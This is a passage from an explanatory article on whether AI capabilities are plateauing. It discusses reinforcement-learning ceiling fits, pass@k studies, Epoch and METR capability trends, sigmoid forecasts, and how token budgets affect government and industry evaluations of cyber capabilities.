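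A second reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, questions how costs are counted. A job that takes a person a week needs more tokens than one that takes an hour, just as it costs more in wages. It proposes measuring the AI's cost as a share of what a human would charge, and considers progress unsustainable only if that share keeps rising. The argument is sensible, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so it gives no evidence about whether that share has risen or fallen.

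The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 tasks has fallen very quickly. The o3 preview scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task, nearly a thousand times what a person would charge, and 19 months later GPT-5.6 scored higher at a negligible cost. Training on ARC-like puzzles may explain some of that drop, so the drop probably overstates how fast reasoning on unfamiliar problems is getting cheaper.

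## Training experiments that fit a ceiling and then move it

When o3 and GPT-5.6 jumped ahead on ARC-AGI, outsiders could only guess what OpenAI had changed. Some research groups have run more controlled experiments on smaller models. They train a model, fit a curve to its scores to estimate the ceiling, then change one part of the training and fit the curve again. The largest set of these experiments, done at Meta by Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

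### Fitting a ceiling to a training run

Most of their runs used reinforcement learning to train the same model, with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model answered each of these 16 times. They then fitted the same kind of saturating curve as in the EdgeBench example to the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct:

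R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the fitted ceiling, on a scale from 0 to 1. C_mid and B correspond to m and b in the EdgeBench formula, except that C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half of its gain over the starting score. A determines the pass rate the run approaches, while B and C_mid affect only how quickly it gets there.

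The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early scores don't follow the curve well. They also trained their best recipe three times to see how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance, and settled on an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling.

### Changes that raised the ceiling

The most striking change was to numerical precision. In these runs, some processors generate solutions while others update the weights. The two groups use different software, so rounding gives the same token slightly different probabilities in each. Each update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so training is very sensitive to small mismatches. The AI company MiniMax had found that the mismatch was worst in the model's output layer and could be reduced by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues did this in their baseline recipe, the fitted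 ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

A forecaster with only the first curve would have concluded that this model could never solve 55% of the held-back problems, however long it trained. The model, the problems and the reward were the same in both runs, and nothing in the first curve showed that rounding was the obstacle. The difference of 0.09 is more than four times the error margin, although that margin comes from a more stable recipe.

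The forecast ceiling of 0.52 might not have held even for the baseline. That recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its solutions were being cut off at the length limit. The ceiling was therefore the level the run would have approached if training had stayed stable.

The ceiling also depended on the rule for updating the weights. Under the baseline's rule, the model stops learning from a token once the token's probability ratio has moved past a set limit. CISPO, a rule that caps the ratio's influence but lets the model keep learning from the token, raised the ceiling by a large margin. Changing only the limit in the baseline's rule also changed the ceiling.

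Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied its scale.

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

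Longer solutions and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed progress toward it. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer solutions had made only 34%. Anyone comparing the two runs at that point would have chosen the standard one, despite its lower ceiling. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score also jumped when its developers doubled the length limit, but they did not fit a ceiling before and after the change.

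Other choices mostly affected speed, including how the training process averages and normalises rewards, whether it penalises long answers, and whether the processors that generate solutions run continuously or alternate with those that update the weights. The line between speed and ceiling isn't sharp, though. Khatri and colleagues say the choice of training problems mainly affects speed, but in one of their early tests, dropping problems that had become easy also raised the ceiling.

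The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Starting from ScaleRL, the researchers reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings were all the same to within the error margin. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because CISPO is less sensitive to numerical errors than the baseline's rule. The fix helped again on the larger Scout model. A researcher who had tested the fix only in the smaller ScaleRL runs would have dismissed it, even though it added 9 points in another recipe.

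### The extrapolation to 100,000 GPU-hours

When the recipe stayed the same and training was stable, the forecasts were accurate. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and got a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

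Doubling the compute was a fairly easy test. By the fitted curve, the longest run had already made about 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000, so little gain remained to predict. The run was more useful for choosing between types of curve. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early points lowered this ceiling to 0.74, while the saturating curve gave 0.645 both times.

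The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which also makes prediction easier than on an unrelated benchmark. And the forecast assumes that training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues suggest tracking the share of solutions cut off at the length limit, since training usually broke down when it reached 10% to 15% with their standard batch size. A forecaster could use that share to anticipate a fall below the fitted curve, but not to tell whether changing the recipe could raise the ceiling.

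### Restarting a stalled run

The experiments at Meta mostly compared separate runs. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia instead continued training two versions of a model that had stopped improving. They had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with ProRL, a 2025 recipe for keeping reinforcement learning going for thousands of steps, and it had plateaued after 3,000 steps. One version still wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the other wrote 512.

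Sampling more solutions makes a rare correct one more likely to turn up. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% with 16 attempts but less than 1% with 512. When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. A small sample can even do harm, because an update that favours the sampled solutions may take probability away from correct solutions outside the sample. Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified single update, that this effect shrinks as the sample grows.

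| Solutions per problem | Extra hours of training | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the plateau | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 solutions, scores rose again slightly on all three groups of tests. The maths score ended 1.3 points above the plateau. After similar training times, it was 0.8 points higher than with 16 solutions. Across more than 10,000 individual test results, the average advantage was only a third of a point, but it was too consistent to be chance. On a few benchmarks, neither version improved steadily.

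Liu and colleagues conclude that plateaus like ProRL's come from too little exploration and are not fundamental limits. Their results show that this plateau wasn't final, but a gain of about a point is weak evidence that much more improvement was possible.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from sampling more solutions per problem or from the larger batch. The new recipe used fewer problems per step, but with 512 solutions to each, the total batch grew from 8,192 solutions to 65,536. Khatri and colleagues had found that larger batches raise the ceiling, while varying the number of solutions per problem between 8 and 32 made little difference if the batch stayed the same size. So the gain may have come from the larger batch, but Liu and colleagues tested only 16 and 512 solutions per problem, which isn't enough to tell.

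### New ability or greater reliability

A model's pass rate can rise after reinforcement learning because it has learned to solve problems that were beyond it before, or because it now reliably solves problems that it used to solve once in a hundred attempts. Researchers try to tell these causes apart with pass@k, by giving the model hundreds of attempts before and after training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several families of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

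A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Its pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

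With enough attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the grade-school test, they looked at 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 and the trained model for 23, so guessing explains little of the result there. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what a model trained this way can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

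Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, then gave it 1,024 attempts at every problem in six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
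| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks, while pass@1024 rose on three and fell on three. Several of the pass@1024 changes mean little. Each AIME exam has only 30 questions, and the fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so a model that guessed would score high with 1,024 attempts.

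The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss. The task is to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, but the model was trained only on maths. Its pass@1024 on the 100 BoxNet problems rose by 17 points, and reached 67.0% in a second run that added 5,000 programming problems to the training. Google's Gemma 3 also solved more of the problems after the maths training, 30 instead of 16, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. One of those problems went from no correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749. Cheng and colleagues compared a pair of plans in which the base model delivered one of the three boxes and the trained model delivered all three. Both plans were in the right format, so the trained model had not just learned to format its answer.

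A model can solve more problems after training without having learned new methods. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises its success rate to 1%, it is almost certain to solve the problem within 1,024 attempts, though it may be using a method it already had. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making existing strategies more or less likely can produce both the gains and the losses. It is still reasonable to call a rise from below 0.3% to 73% a new ability in practice, since nobody could have relied on the model to solve that problem before.

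They also had another AI model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 solutions per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample from the base model.

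Narrowing can remove good strategies as well as bad ones. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training on maths and code, the model wrote only programs that were too slow. Across the benchmark, the trained model failed 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

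If standard reinforcement learning can't learn from problems that the model never solves, the obvious remedy is to help it solve some. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They worked in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves rarely or never.
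2. It trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, half rarely solved and half just out of reach.
3. Reinforcement learning continues on problems of suitable difficulty, so that some attempts succeed and the model has something to learn from.

Average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The training is partly distillation because it uses the teacher's solutions, so the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found. The limit they described seems to hold fairly well for standard reinforcement learning on maths, but a small amount of outside help was enough to exceed it.

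For a forecaster, a base model's score over many attempts is a better guide than its score on one. Qwen's base model solved 15.7% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each and 66.1% with 64. A forecaster could have seen from the second figure that training had room to improve the first, which later rose to 44.4% after training on maths and code. But repeated failure does not rule out later success, since Gemma learned to solve a BoxNet problem that it had failed 1,024 times before training.

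### The same curves on other benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues made their forecasts for problems like those in the training set. Cheng and colleagues tried the same saturating curve on five separate benchmarks, using two Qwen training runs, one on maths alone and one on maths and code. They fitted the curve to the first 200 steps, and also fitted a line that has no ceiling and is straight in the logarithm of compute. Then they continued both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute.

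Over the first 200 steps, the saturating curve and the straight line were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the line, while the run with added code flattened as the curve predicted. The early scores barely indicated which run would level off. Predictions were good for the maths benchmarks and for the average of all five, but less reliable for programming and planning.

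Some of the fitted ceilings were meaningless. For the maths run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, although the model had scored only 35.3% by step 200. For the maths-and-code run on the same benchmark, the ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, so the difference came only from the choice of unit. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

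Another of their models scored far above the ceilings for the AIME exams. They fine-tuned the same Qwen base model on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, where the ceilings fitted to the two reinforcement learning runs were 36% and 47%, and 48.7% on AIME 2025, where the ceilings were 26% and 36%.

The fine-tuning made the model worse at other tasks. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. The method also needs a stronger model to write the solutions, so a developer whose model is already the best available could not use it in the same way.

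## Capability trends over time

Cheng and colleagues knew what they had changed between one training run and the next. Researchers have much less control when they compare the best AI scores over the years, because many companies change their models, data, tools and prompts at the same time. Those scores can show that progress slowed down or sped up, and roughly when, but they can't isolate the cause, since nobody can rerun the same years without the new technique.

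### Speech recognition and Go

Two older fields went through long flat periods before language models existed. In speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. On recorded telephone conversations, the rate fell during the 1990s and then barely moved for about a decade. Systems of that period matched sounds to words with a statistical method called Gaussian mixtures. In 2011, a Microsoft team replaced this method with a deep neural network and cut errors by about a third. The team trained both systems on the same recordings, so its comparison is better evidence of the cause than the historical record is.

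Computer Go went through two periods of slow progress. For roughly ten years before 2006, the best programs improved slowly, and strong amateurs could beat them even after giving them an enormous head start. Programs then began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many partly random games and concentrating on the promising ones. By 2012, a program could beat a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. Progress slowed again for about three years, until DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with deep neural networks and beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015. Faster computers helped throughout, and a plot of playing strength by year can't separate their effect from that of the new methods.

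### The change of pace in 2024

The broadest record of language model capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI selected the 17 that set a new top score and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

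| Date | Model | Reasoning model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 125.8 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | No | 126.6 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 132.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 135.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 |

In the eleven months after GPT-4's release, the highest score on the index rose by less than one point. Someone in February 2024 could have called that a plateau, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

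The faster pace seems to have begun before the release of reasoning models, the obvious explanation for it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated breakpoint and after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for it, which runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Ordinary models had also begun to improve faster before o1-preview, gaining more than 5 points between February and May.

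Part of the mismatch may arise because Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet. Suppose progress ran at 8.3 points a year until September 2024, then jumped by 3 points and continued at 15.5 points a year. The second line rises 7.2 points a year faster than the first, so extending it backwards closes the 3-point gap in 3/7.2 of a year, or five months. A sudden jump in September can therefore look like a change of slope in April.

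The acceleration is fairly well supported. When Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, two lines fit the data better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities when it compared eight kinds of curve. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of a record and checked its predictions for the following months. On three of four measures (the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR), the best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

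The fourth measure, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The split into two lines doesn't show that reasoning training caused the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computation per answer, and had them write out their reasoning. The three faster measures also emphasize programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

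Finding a cause takes information from inside a company. In November 2026, METR reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version of the report, so outsiders largely cannot check it.

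### Measuring tasks by how long people take

An index made of benchmark scores has no natural unit. METR's 50% time horizon instead describes a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long each takes them. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

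Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a two-hour horizon and β at 1, it would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

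On METR's first set of tasks, the best model's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) then enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the acceleration in late 2024 look sharper, because the best models' horizons had spent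 the previous year and a half growing through the easier range and then grew faster through the harder one.

### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fitted a coming plateau as well as it fitted continued exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid:

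horizon = γ × σ(δ1 × release date + δ2)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They report the date rather than the ceiling, but one gives the other. At the inflection σ is exactly one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that day:

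- METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released on 9 July.
- 6 June falls 51 days into the 84 days between them, where a straight line gives about 103 minutes.
- Twice that is 206 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours.

The fitted curve misses the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, so its actual ceiling could be about 10 minutes higher or lower.

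METR had already added a higher estimate to its public chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate was for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the fit. The table gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
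| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not given | 719 (about 300–3,960) |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 40% above the 206-minute ceiling, but its interval is wide enough that the true value could be below the ceiling. In March 2026, METR found a statistical mistake in its method and says fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 231 minutes, still above the ceiling, and correcting the other recent models would also lower the ceiling somewhat.

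Later models have scores only on the enlarged set, where GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, so comparing them directly with 206 minutes would be unfair. Repeating the calculation with the new estimates for o3 and GPT-5 roughly adjusts for this, and gives a horizon of 163 minutes on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 326 minutes, about five and a half hours. Opus 4.5 is just below that ceiling. Opus 4.6, whose estimate already includes the March correction, is at more than twice the ceiling.

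The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks hard enough to set an upper bound. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Excluding tasks whose text is public lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce the 12-hour figure by 30%, and METR can't rule out a 60% reduction, which would bring it to just under 5 hours.

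The sigmoid's ceiling was almost certainly too low. For it to be right, the horizon estimates would have to be much too high for more than one model. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 6 hours, roughly half that of Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives its horizon as roughly 16 hours.

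### Why the curve fitted so well

The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This measure favours the sigmoid, which Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20 minutes on GPT-5 adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5 minutes, adds only 25. The few models from 2025 therefore largely determine the sigmoid. It also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

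METR's original study had also tried a sigmoid and, according to Ge and colleagues, put the inflection point far in the future. METR considers such a curve a poor fit to its data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of a logistic curve, the kind of sigmoid used here, looks like an exponential. If growth hasn't visibly slowed, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Adding one model, Opus 4.5, would have moved the ceiling here.

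*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the curve first among wrongly predicted plateaus, ahead of official forecasts of solar power. The essay treats the curve as a prediction, which is harsher than the paper deserves. Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of such growth were fragile. The ICML conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps the disclaimer. Still, Ge and colleagues had used the inflection date as evidence that a plateau might be near, and the later measurements greatly weaken that evidence.

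The essay's own rule for a trend that nobody understands is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. It dates the current trend from 2019, seven years before the essay appeared, which gives a 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the trend will end within two years. This result depends heavily on which trend a forecaster counts, and the rule doesn't determine that. The faster trend that began with o1-preview was about 20 months old when the essay appeared, so the same formula gives a 55% chance.

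### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which makes a different prediction and needs separate treatment. It splits a model's horizon into a base ability, from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning ability:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for ordinary models. The researchers multiply the two abilities because, they argue, reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much more capable. In their fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability, shortly after o1-preview, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base models were slowing down, so the combined trend looked like one unbroken exponential.

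They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified case, in which each technology follows a sigmoid, the inflections are evenly spaced, and the sigmoids are multiplied together. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially well before its inflection and is nearly flat well after it. With three technologies, all three contribute exponential growth at first. The product's growth rate then falls as each one matures, and the product levels off after the last inflection. A forecaster who saw only the early growth would have no sign that it would level off.

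The theorem doesn't account for 2024, when METR's time horizons began doubling faster. In a plain product of sigmoids, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each factor's growth rate is always falling. The full two-part model can speed up because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover that model. The theorem also fixes the number of technologies in advance, so the final plateau follows from the assumption that no more will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, continued progress depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and curve fitting can't show whether one will come.

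Opus 4.6's result refutes the simple sigmoid but not the two-part model, which stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every 196 days, METR's exact figure for the trend since 2019, gives about 7 hours by that date, or between 11 and 12 hours on the enlarged task set. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February, so the two-part model and the exponential were probably both too low, but this does not show which has the right shape after July. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged task set, which left almost no room to observe whether progress had plateaued.

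METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against an early plateau, but it covers less than five months after the two curves diverge and uses a changed set of tasks. The flattening predicted by the two-part model will remain untested until someone compares both curves with results from old and new models on the same long tasks.

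The result may also depend on the kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that, at 80% reliability, time horizons on the company's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real tasks are messier and harder to score, so growth could be slower on them even if it is still exponential on METR's tasks.

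## Reports from evaluations of dangerous capabilities

A model's measured time horizon depends on how much computation the evaluator allows, and so do its scores in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or manipulating people. Companies and governments use these tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, so an underestimate can lead them to release a model more dangerous than they think. In several published cases, later work raised a low or flat score on such a test.

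### Ten to fifty times the usual budget

Evaluators cap how many tokens or steps an agent may use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that these caps made little difference until recently. Many models plateaued early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures, so a higher cap mostly raised the cost.

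AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested the effect of larger budgets on some of their private hacking tasks, using models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models benefited somewhat from the larger budgets, but the newest ones benefited more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The usual caps had been roughly adequate for the older models but were misleading for the newer ones.

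A budget of 50 million tokens covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent usually rereads its history at every step, so with 100,000 tokens of history, ten steps use up a million.

Long runs also need a way around the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. AISI used context compaction, which keeps a shortened record of the earlier work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in AISI's experiments on other benchmarks. When the running history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of the earlier turns, and the scaffold replaced those turns with it. Without compaction or a similar method, a long run ends or loses its beginning when the window fills up, and the score stops rising whether or not the model could have gone further. McFadyen and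 colleagues warn that limits on turns or time can also produce a false plateau.

AISI's success rates rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues assumed a similar trend for GSM8K, but with parameters instead of tokens. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

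On a linear scale, such a curve is easy to mistake for a plateau. In the same example, increasing the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, while increasing it from 48 million to 50 million adds only 0.3. The trend can't continue past 100%, but AISI's data don't show where it ends.

### What a success costs

At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The main expense is repeating many tasks several times.

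To choose a budget, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task:

| Spending limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| $5 | 5 | $40 | $8 |
| $20 | 6 | $107 | $18 |

These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. Few attempts have time to succeed under a low limit, while under a high one the evaluator pays for long runs that went wrong early. AISI suggests that the lowest point on this curve can help evaluators avoid overspending. Stopping there makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but not for finding the limit of a model's ability. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at $5 would have missed the sixth success, and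 on a harder task the late success might be the only one.

AISI acknowledges that its study covered only cybersecurity and had too few runs to give precise success rates, so the curves and plateaus could change with more data. AISI also couldn't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the model clearly matters, but part of the difference may come from how well each model summarises its own work.

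### The budget also changes the trend

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, applied the same idea to time horizons, which AISI measures at 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. It estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. As models improve, more of the tasks within their reach run into the cap, and progress looks slower than it is. AISI had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million.

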